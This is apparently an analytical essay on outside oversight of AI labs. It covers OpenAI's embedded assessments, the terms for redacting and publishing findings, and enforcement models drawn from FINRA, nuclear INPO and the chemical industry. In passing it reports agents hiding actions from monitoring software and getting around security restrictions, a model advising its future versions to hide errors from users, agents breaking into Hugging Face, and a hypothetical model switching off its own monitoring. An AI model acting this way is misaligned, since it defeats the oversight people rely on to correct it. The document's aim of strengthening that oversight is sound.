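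A shared monitor would attract thieves because one break-in could yield secrets from every lab. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The incidents show that an evaluator with a few dozen specialists can attract attackers well before it becomes an industry's official monitor.

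Courts can also order a monitor to disclose secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a federal court's order that the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The subscribers who are suing four AI companies over Amodei's proposal might ask for a monitor's files. The monitor could not promise to refuse such a request, but it could promise to warn the lab and to ask the judge to keep the material confidential.

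A monitor has less to lose in either case if it keeps little in its own offices, perhaps only its findings and a list of the evidence behind them. The detailed notes could stay at the lab, but a lab that ended a supervisor's access would then hold the notes that supported an unwelcome finding. The monitor should therefore deposit an encrypted copy of the notes with an independent custodian every week and split the key with the custodian, so that neither the lab nor a thief could open the copy alone.

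## Interviewing staff and publishing findings

The METR and Redwood researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring software in the summer of 2026 and then gave the company a 61-page report. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the software, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. The public received only a broad summary, published on 22 October, ten weeks after the tests ended. Reuters reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public version, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

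The full report was useful to OpenAI, which could repair the flaws. A customer deciding whether to let an OpenAI agent into its systems had only the summary and could not tell how much it left out. Access does little for the public when the lab controls what outsiders can publish. It could even mislead people, because a lab can truthfully advertise that outsiders examined it while those outsiders cannot explain what worried them.

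METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI's next round shows how much it was willing to allow.

### Four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different subject and different terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Size or length | Access | Audience |
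|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | Saved versions of the model, records of its work, monitoring records | The public, after redactions |
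| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | The public for released models; a board committee for everything |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Continuing work by embedded researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

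OpenAI has published one example of the behaviour that Apollo will look for. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will be able to query versions of a model saved at different points in training, and to read records of its reasoning and rewards. It could therefore look for when such behaviour began, instead of having to guess from tests of the finished model.

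Training records can also show that a test result is misleading. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. He argues that only someone with the training data and test logs can establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

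METR's first assessment has a narrower subject but gives METR more freedom. It will study one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring software missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the monitoring software but have not settled its scope.

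Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. It plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. This should include information on how test results affect release decisions, since even a good test does little if managers ignore a bad result.

Goodfire's work differs from the rest. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling its own researchers the "primary audience". Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work could make models safer, but thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and a monitor probably shouldn't count it as independent supervision.

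Thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be a monitor's main job. The pilot is still a useful precedent, because a monitor would face the same questions about whom its supervisors can talk to and what they can publish.

### One finding's route to the public

OpenAI's protocol for the assessments covers their scope, a secure site, conversations with staff, disputes and publication. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at OpenAI wants to tell an assessor from Apollo that in October an internal model switched off the monitoring on its own runs for two hours, and that her team restored the monitoring without recording an incident. The terms described below are real.

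The finding first has to fall within the agreed scope. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is limited to particular claims, models and periods. The engineer's story bears directly on one of the claims, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. But Apollo might have no right to pursue the story if the model is not on the agreed list or the agreed period begins in November. METR could follow it up only if the model came from the training run METR is studying.

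An assessor can ask OpenAI to widen the scope. Transluce has promised to publish what additional access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This promise gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which protects trade secrets but also keeps the evidence with the company. An Apollo researcher who wanted a second opinion on the two missing hours would need OpenAI's agreement to show the logs to an outside specialist.

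OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI will therefore learn that the person wants to talk before Apollo learns what they have to say, and the person might reasonably decide not to come forward.

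OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for this rule. An engineer who doesn't know the terms of the assessment might reveal how an unreleased model works, and managers may want the assessors to hear from whoever knows the subject best. But the people who know most about a hidden incident are often those a manager would not think to list or would prefer to leave out.

Even if OpenAI approves the conversation and the engineer tells Apollo everything, Apollo cannot publish it on her word alone. It needs either independent evidence or an attestation, which is a lab's formal confirmation of a fact. There is a good argument for this requirement, since the engineer might have misunderstood what she saw, and a false accusation would damage both OpenAI and Apollo. A confirmed fact is also harder for the company to dispute later.

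OpenAI may have strong reasons not to confirm the finding. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A lawyer defending that case would be reluctant to let OpenAI sign a statement describing another incident. The company could instead offer to confirm that "monitoring was interrupted on some runs in October and later restored". This would be true, but it leaves out that the model caused the interruption.

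Independent evidence is therefore much more valuable to Apollo than an attestation. The assessors can use the engineer's tip to choose which runs to examine, and they might find commands in the model's logs that turned off the monitoring. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The assessors would have to judge whether a stated reason was the real one, which is difficult without seeing the document.

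OpenAI could then ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce could not publish the same finding, even if OpenAI confirmed every detail, because its agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

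If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or a redaction, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings, so at least some people with authority over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so nobody outside the organisation decides the dispute.

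The last step before publication is a waiting period. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, which included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The November protocol has a section on "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security. Google's Project Zero, for example, looks for flaws in other companies' software and normally allows them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

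Delaying publication makes sense if the model's method of switching off monitoring would still work, but little sense if OpenAI fixed the problem in October. The delay should start when the assessor tells the lab about a flaw, because starting it at the final report would add months. It should also cover only the details that someone could exploit, so Apollo could publish that a model had disabled its monitoring while withholding the method for another month or two.

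After all these steps, Apollo's report might contain any of the following:

- "In October an internal model disabled monitoring on its own runs for two hours. OpenAI did not record an incident."
- "We found one attempt at subversion during internal use. OpenAI redacted the details."
- "OpenAI declined to confirm information relevant to this claim, which limits our conclusion."
- Nothing about the event, because the model was outside the agreed scope or the engineer decided not to talk.

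Any of the weaker versions could appear without OpenAI lying, and no single step looks outrageous. But the losses add up. If a finding had a 90% chance of getting through each of five steps intact, it would have only a 59% chance of getting through all five.

### The October dismissals

The engineer also has to believe that she won't lose her job for talking. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

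Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

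OpenAI gives a very different account. It says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. The company's statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further.

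Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. OpenAI has not described the further breach, and companies often have good reasons to keep such details private. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, although Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns in writing. It is also possible for someone to break a confidentiality rule and for managers to enforce it more eagerly because that person is a critic.

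Korbak's dismissal affects other staff in much the same way whichever account is right. If OpenAI dismissed him for doing his job, others have reason to avoid similar work. If he broke a rule, they still don't know what it forbids, because neither side has explained what he shared. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Employees who even partly believe her will answer an assessor's questions as briefly as possible.

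After the dismissals, the three urged OpenAI in an open letter to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and five weeks later it announced the four assessments. That counts in its favour, since Balesni had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

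A monitor could reduce the fear by having the lab give its staff, before an assessment starts, a short written list of what they must not tell supervisors, such as customers' data and legal advice. Staff could safely discuss anything else. If the lab later dismissed someone who had spoken to a supervisor, it would have to give the monitor's outside directors its reasons and evidence in confidence. The directors could not reinstate the person, but they could say publicly whether the evidence supported the lab's explanation. Having that evidence on file would make it much easier to enforce a contractual promise against retaliation, like the one that could fill the gaps in whistleblower law.

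### Altman's pledge and the terms

OpenAI's critics compare the pilot with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators on 12 September. Balesni recalls watching evaluators negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access shortly before he left. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because he thought Altman had already agreed to much more than the evaluators were asking for.

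Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she told NPR, referring to the messaging service OpenAI's staff use.

If supervisors could not read Slack messages, they would find it harder to establish when staff discovered a break-in. The official record might begin on Thursday, when somebody opened a file, even though two engineers had discussed strange network traffic on Slack on Monday. Supervisors would then have to find those engineers, get permission to interview them and rely on their memory of the date.

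OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list, and they have a process for turning what they learn informally into a statement from the company. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

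The critics are asking whether the access matches Altman's promise, but Ahmad's answer is about whether it is useful. She may well be right about the tools and models. Apollo will see training records that outsiders rarely get, and it called the pilot an ambitious first step. Under one of the four agreements, though, the access does not match the promise. Transluce said in its announcement that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". A new OpenAI researcher could also expect to use Slack and talk to colleagues without asking the company first, which the six people from Apollo cannot do.

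It is unclear whether OpenAI intends to fulfil Altman's pledge. Korbak thinks it was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, OpenAI's announcement presented the assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. He still welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners, and hopes it leads to something better. Transluce's second assessment will be an early test, since both sides intend it to have broader access.

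### METR's terms for every lab

In October, METR proposed private interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, which would have changed what happened to the engineer's story at several points. METR also wanted to run independent experiments on unreleased models, with access to code and infrastructure like an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones reports that this access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

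Private interviews would make the largest difference, because OpenAI would not have to learn who had talked. Managers could still see who enters the interview room, so supervisors could hide the employees who ask to talk among others chosen at random. If supervisors interviewed 30 employees each quarter, three of whom had asked to talk, a manager guessing from the full list would have a one-in-ten chance of picking one of the three.

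Supervisors should also avoid revealing a source through their follow-up questions. For example, they could request OpenAI's monitoring records for all of October rather than ask whether a model disabled its monitoring on 14 October. This is slower, and the managers of a small team might guess the source anyway, but it gives the lab a fair chance to correct a mistaken story without knowing who told it.

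Evidence of risk would also overlap with trade secrets in the engineer's case, an overlap that Reuters' source called a main cause of disputes. To prove that a model could disable the software, Apollo might need to explain how OpenAI's software works, and a competitor would learn from the explanation. A confidential annex solves most of this problem. The public report would give the conclusion and its consequences, and the annex would give the technical evidence to a few people with no stake in a lab, such as government specialists.

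Each evaluator currently has to negotiate such terms itself. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each of its assessors, with very different amounts of time and access. An evaluator that insists on better terms can lose the work to one that accepts worse. This is perhaps the best argument for a shared monitor, which could write one set of publication rules into the protocol for every lab. OpenAI could then refuse private interviews only by refusing to join. However, the labs might negotiate the common rules together and settle on the terms that suited them best.

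### Who can block, redact or delay a report

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements vary more by evaluator than by company. A lab with a right to approve or redact a report also has some power to delay it, because the evaluator has to wait for the lab's answer.

| Arrangement | Can the lab block publication? | What can the lab redact? | Can the lab delay the report? | What can the evaluator say about the gaps? |
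|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes, by refusing approval | In effect, anything | Yes, by withholding approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Specified material | Possibly, while it reviews the draft | It can challenge a redaction publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined material | Possibly, while it reviews the draft | It can question a redaction without revealing the content |
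| OpenAI, monitoring test of summer 2026 (METR and Redwood) | The evaluators agreed to publish only a summary | Sensitive information | Possibly; the summary took ten weeks | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Not the conclusions, but it can block staff accounts that nobody has confirmed | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, for a disclosure period | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
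| OpenAI, Transluce | Yes, for results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, for a disclosure period | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |
| OpenAI, METR | No, as OpenAI describes the pilot | Confidential information | Yes, for a disclosure period | Depends on OpenAI's general protocol |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Most findings are for OpenAI's own use; Goodfire will publish some | Confidential information | Yes, for a disclosure period | Depends on OpenAI's general protocol |

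A right to describe the gaps is worth having even when the evaluator cannot fill them. Imagine 100 assessments, of which 20 uncover a serious problem. Labs remove important evidence from 16 of those 20 reports. They also remove it from 24 of the other 80, to protect trade secrets. If evaluators may not mention redactions, a reader of any one report can say only that there is a 20% chance of a serious problem. If they may, the reader can do much better:

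- When the evaluator says that the lab removed important evidence, the chance is 16 in 40, or 40%.
- When the evaluator says that it removed none, the chance is 4 in 60, or about 7%.

Telling readers about each redaction also benefits an honest lab, which can show that it had little to hide, and it gives labs a reason to ask for fewer redactions.

The advantage disappears if labs redact everything by habit. If they removed important evidence from 64 of the 80 harmless reports, the chance of a serious problem after a redaction would be 16 in 80, which is 20% again. Evaluators therefore need to say both that evidence was redacted and how it affects the findings. Apollo's terms allow this. For example, it could write that the missing evidence makes OpenAI's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggests.

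METR's heavily redacted October assessment at Anthropic showed that describing what a report leaves out does not give readers the missing information. An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted version could check METR's judgement on readers' behalf, as a backcheck tests an auditor's measurements.

An evaluator also cannot describe a gap it doesn't know about. If the engineer gives up when she learns that Apollo has to involve OpenAI, Apollo may know only that somebody wanted to talk and then changed her mind. A monitor should publish how many employees asked to talk to supervisors each quarter and how many withdrew after the lab found out.

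## Acting on a breach

A monitor's finding that a lab broke the protocol has force only if the lab stands to lose something because of it. Even if the monitor publishes everything it wants about the breach, the lab may lose customers, or it may acknowledge the findings and carry on as before.

### What a lab could lose

| Sanction | What the lab loses | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
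| Publicity | Reputation, and perhaps sales | Customers, investors and the press | They may not notice, or may have nowhere better to go |
| Pressure from other members | Standing among its peers | The heads of the other labs | They may have broken the same rule |
| Loss of membership | Its certificate and its say in the rules | The monitor's board | The lab can go on building models |
| Contractual penalty | Money | The monitor, or a court if the lab won't pay | The breach may have earned the lab far more |
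| Insurance | Cheaper cover, or any cover | Insurers | A rich lab can do without |
| Referral to a public authority | Money, or the right to continue | A regulator or court | It is slow, and the lab must have broken a law |

Anyone can publicly accuse a lab without its agreement, but if the accuser lacks access, the accusation easily turns into an argument about the facts. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. Most customers had no way to tell who was right. A monitor that had read the lab's records could at least have established what happened.

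Contractual penalties work best if the monitor already holds the money. It could then deduct a penalty from a deposit that each lab paid at the start, without having to sue. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum that reasonably estimates the harm, but are wary of one meant purely to punish, so the protocol should include the reasoning behind each amount. Penalties should not go into the monitor's budget, or labs will suspect that it fines them to pay its staff.

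Expelling a lab needs more care, because a board of competitors that shuts out a rival risks an antitrust suit. The outside directors should make that decision, under published rules and after a hearing.

### How FINRA punishes brokers

FINRA, the labs' favourite model for a monitor, is a private nonprofit that oversees roughly 3,200 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. Member firms pay charges based on their revenue, staff, branches and trades. These charges raise well over $1bn a year, and no single firm pays enough to threaten the budget by leaving. Member firms elect seven of the governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms, but public governors outnumber all industry governors combined.

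Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that leaves FINRA or loses its membership can therefore no longer trade securities with the public.

FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest ones annually. Between visits FINRA analyses trading records, and firms have to report certain events, such as a customer's complaint of theft, within 30 days of when they "knew or should have known" about them. An AI protocol could usefully copy that wording, because a lab would then be in breach if it failed to notice an obvious break-in.

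FINRA cannot issue a court subpoena, but it can demand documents and testimony from any firm or broker it oversees. If someone refuses outright, FINRA normally bars them from the industry. This is a much stronger power than an embedded evaluator's right to ask for an interview, since someone who ignores the evaluator keeps their job and may please their manager.

Most FINRA disciplinary cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case. The panel is usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but not increase it. It also has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

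FINRA's largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57m and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6m for failures that included outages and misleading information. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue the previous year. A fine that size would hurt most companies, but probably not enough to make one abandon a profitable line of business.

Some critics think FINRA is too gentle. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. FINRA said in its defence that he ran the fraud through his advisory business, which it had no authority to inspect. The SEC did have that authority and missed the fraud too. Even where FINRA has authority, its sanctions don't always keep offenders out of the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about half of financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct,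 and that 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year.

FINRA also struggles to collect fines from people who leave the industry. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue for an unpaid fine, so brokers who have already left can often ignore theirs. Brokers who want to keep working have to pay. FINRA therefore relies on its control over who may work in the industry to enforce fines, and a private AI monitor would have no such control.

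Brokers complain that FINRA is too powerful because it exercises something like government authority without the constitutional limits on a government agency. Alpine Securities made this argument in court when FINRA was trying to expel it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed on one point, that FINRA could not expel it through a fast-track hearing before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that expulsion would put Alpine out of business and that a private body should not have the final say on that. It refused to halt the proceedings entirely, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

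The Alpine ruling would matter little to SAFA as its founders now plan it. SAFA could expel a member without a government agency's approval, because no law would require the lab to belong and it could keep training models after it was expelled. If Congress made membership compulsory, expulsion would become a serious threat, and SAFA would need a public agency to review its decisions, as the SEC reviews FINRA's.

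### How nuclear operators police one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's supervisor, has never fined anyone. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the power companies had founded INPO in Atlanta by the end of the year. They fund it, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

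INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years for about two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, watches crews in the control room, follows maintenance jobs and asks people why they do things as they do. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives the grade and report to the company but does not publish them, partly so that staff will talk openly about mistakes.

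The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives the name and grade of every plant. An executive with a failing plant had to sit among colleagues who knew about it and feared for their own businesses.

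Grades also affect insurance premiums. The power companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. A bad grade therefore costs a company money even if it doesn't embarrass the chief executive. The companies also have a financial reason to want honest grades, because they pay for one another's accidents through the insurer.

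INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had by then twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant. The agency made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Rees's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner drew up a recovery plan, and INPO's president told the company bluntly that the plan did not deal with the failures of its senior managers. The company's chairman and president both left early in 1988. By then the plant was shut and losing money, and its owner needed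 the NRC's permission to reopen it, so peer pressure alone probably does not explain their departure.

Rees judged INPO a great success, and unplanned automatic shutdowns did fall, from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to one or two by the early 1990s. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so nobody can isolate INPO's effect by comparing its members with similar plants outside it. Rees worked mainly from interviews and documents, which are better evidence of how the pressure operated than of how much it improved safety.

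Several things have changed since he wrote. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so some operators can no longer pass the cost of safety on to their customers. In 2000 the NRC began to publish regular performance measures for each plant, so the public no longer depends on INPO, which keeps its grades secret. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and approve reactors faster. Critics fear the order will weaken the NRC, which gives INPO's advice much of its influence.

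### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The chemical industry tried peer pressure without a regulator's backing. A 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

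The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to run a pollution prevention scheme but could choose their own targets, so, as King and Lenox point out, a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never had.

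To see what difference the programme made, King and Lenox used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

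Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. That isn't necessarily bad, since they had the most to learn. But members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

The evidence that membership slowed companies down is shaky. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and they advise caution about claiming the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that there is no sign the programme made its members cleaner.

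King and Lenox's explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. They call such a scheme a potential "smoke screen", because companies that all sign one code look alike, which hides what their separate responses to public pressure would have revealed. An AI protocol could have the same effect. Customers can now see that Anthropic and OpenAI give access to different evaluators on different terms, but they would know less if both companies displayed a SAFA certificate that no lab had ever lost.

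They suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the industry but can find out what a company is doing. The chemical industry later moved in that direction. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reported that its Responsible Care programme included mandatory compliance and auditing, and the American Chemistry Council says in *Responsible Care®* that all its members must still take part. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that programmes that work use the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups to discipline members, and often use third parties to check them. He also wrote that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

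### An unmonitored training run

A hypothetical lab's protocol requires monitoring software to read everything a model does with outside tools during training. On day 20 of a 90-day run, the software begins to fail, and engineers say a repair will take three weeks. The head of research decides to continue the run without it, and as far as anyone can tell, nothing escapes.

*A body like FINRA* would probably receive monitoring records automatically, as FINRA receives records of trades, so its staff could notice the gap within a day or two. Without automatic records, they might not learn of it until the next inspection. They would demand the relevant messages and question the head of research, who would risk a ban from the industry by refusing. FINRA can also seek a temporary order to stop harmful conduct while a case continues. An equivalent power over training would be more useful than any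 fine, because the danger lasts only as long as the training run. The fine would come months or years later, and the public would usually learn of the case when the monitor filed formal charges or announced a settlement.

*A body like INPO* might learn of the breach from the lab itself, since the report would stay private. INPO has long collected reports of problems at one plant and warned the others. Its AI counterpart could tell the other labs within days that the software had a fault, without naming the lab. That could prevent the same failure elsewhere, which a fine two years later would not. If the lab kept quiet, a visiting team might find the gap up to two years afterwards. The lab's grade would then fall, its chief executive would face the other chief executives at the next meeting, and its premiums would rise, but the public would probably never learn of the breach.

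*SAFA as reported* is harder to predict. It would write rules for reporting incidents, but the lab could argue that a software failure with no known escape does not count as an incident. The auditor might find the gap at the next audit, but nobody has said whether the auditor would have to tell SAFA or what SAFA would do about it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, which might give SAFA somewhere to send a serious case.

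*An evaluator whose only power is to publish* would find the three-week gap in monitoring records if it were studying that run. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including its monitoring records, so METR would probably notice such a gap there. It would have no particular reason to hear about a gap in another run. METR's report would appear some months later, after OpenAI had proposed redactions.

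| | Who learns of the gap | How soon | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body like FINRA | The monitor, then the public | Days with automatic records; otherwise at the next inspection | A fine, possibly the run itself, and the head of research's career |
| Body like INPO | The monitor, the other labs and the insurer | Days if the lab reports it; up to two years if not | Standing, higher premiums, and its privacy if it resists |
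| SAFA as reported | The auditor, and perhaps SAFA | Probably at the next audit | Nothing that anyone has specified |
| Evaluator that can only publish | The evaluator, then its readers | Months, if the run is within its scope | Reputation, and perhaps customers |

The lab's gain from the breach may be larger than any of these losses. If the new model is worth $20m a day, as in the earlier example of testing before release, training through the three weeks gains the lab $420m. If it cares only about money, it will stop for repairs only when:

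(chance of discovery) × (loss if discovered) > $420m

With a 30% chance of discovery, the loss would have to exceed $1.4bn, and Robinhood's record fine was about 4% of that. With automatic records and a 95% chance of discovery, a loss of $442m would be enough. That is still far more than the $72m deposit the largest lab would pay in the earlier hypothetical budget.

A monitor is unlikely to collect fines of that size under a voluntary contract. But it could take away the gain if the labs agreed beforehand to delay the release of any model trained without monitoring. The delay would last as long as the monitoring was off, plus the time supervisors need to examine the model. The head of research would then save no time by skipping the repair, provided somebody noticed before the launch. Small penalties would still be useful for small breaches, because a lab that saves $2m a year by neglecting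 its incident reports would notice a $10m deduction from its deposit.

### What nuclear power had and AI does not

INPO's peer pressure depended on conditions that its admirers often omit when they recommend it for other industries. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list several, including the small number of companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the threat of intervention by the NRC, the "gorilla in the closet". AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American agency can order one to stop a training run as the NRC can order a reactor to close.

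The European Commission is the closest thing AI has to such an agency. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. A lab with revenue of $50bn could be fined up to $1.5bn, which is enough to outweigh the gain in the training example even at a 30% chance of discovery. However, European law mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so a model that stays inside a Californian lab is much harder for the Commission to regulate. In the United States the White House Accord is voluntary, so a lab that broke it would face no legal penalty.

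Nuclear operators also share liability by law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator can owe up to about $160m for each reactor it runs. A company with ten reactors could lose about $1.6bn because of a competitor's mistake, so it has a strong reason to ask INPO how safely that competitor runs its plants.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google owed nothing and may even have gained customers. They did share some of the political damage, and California's attorney general said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But the chemical companies also shared a reputation, and King and Lenox warn that an industry can protect its reputation by influencing public opinion instead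 of addressing the underlying problem.

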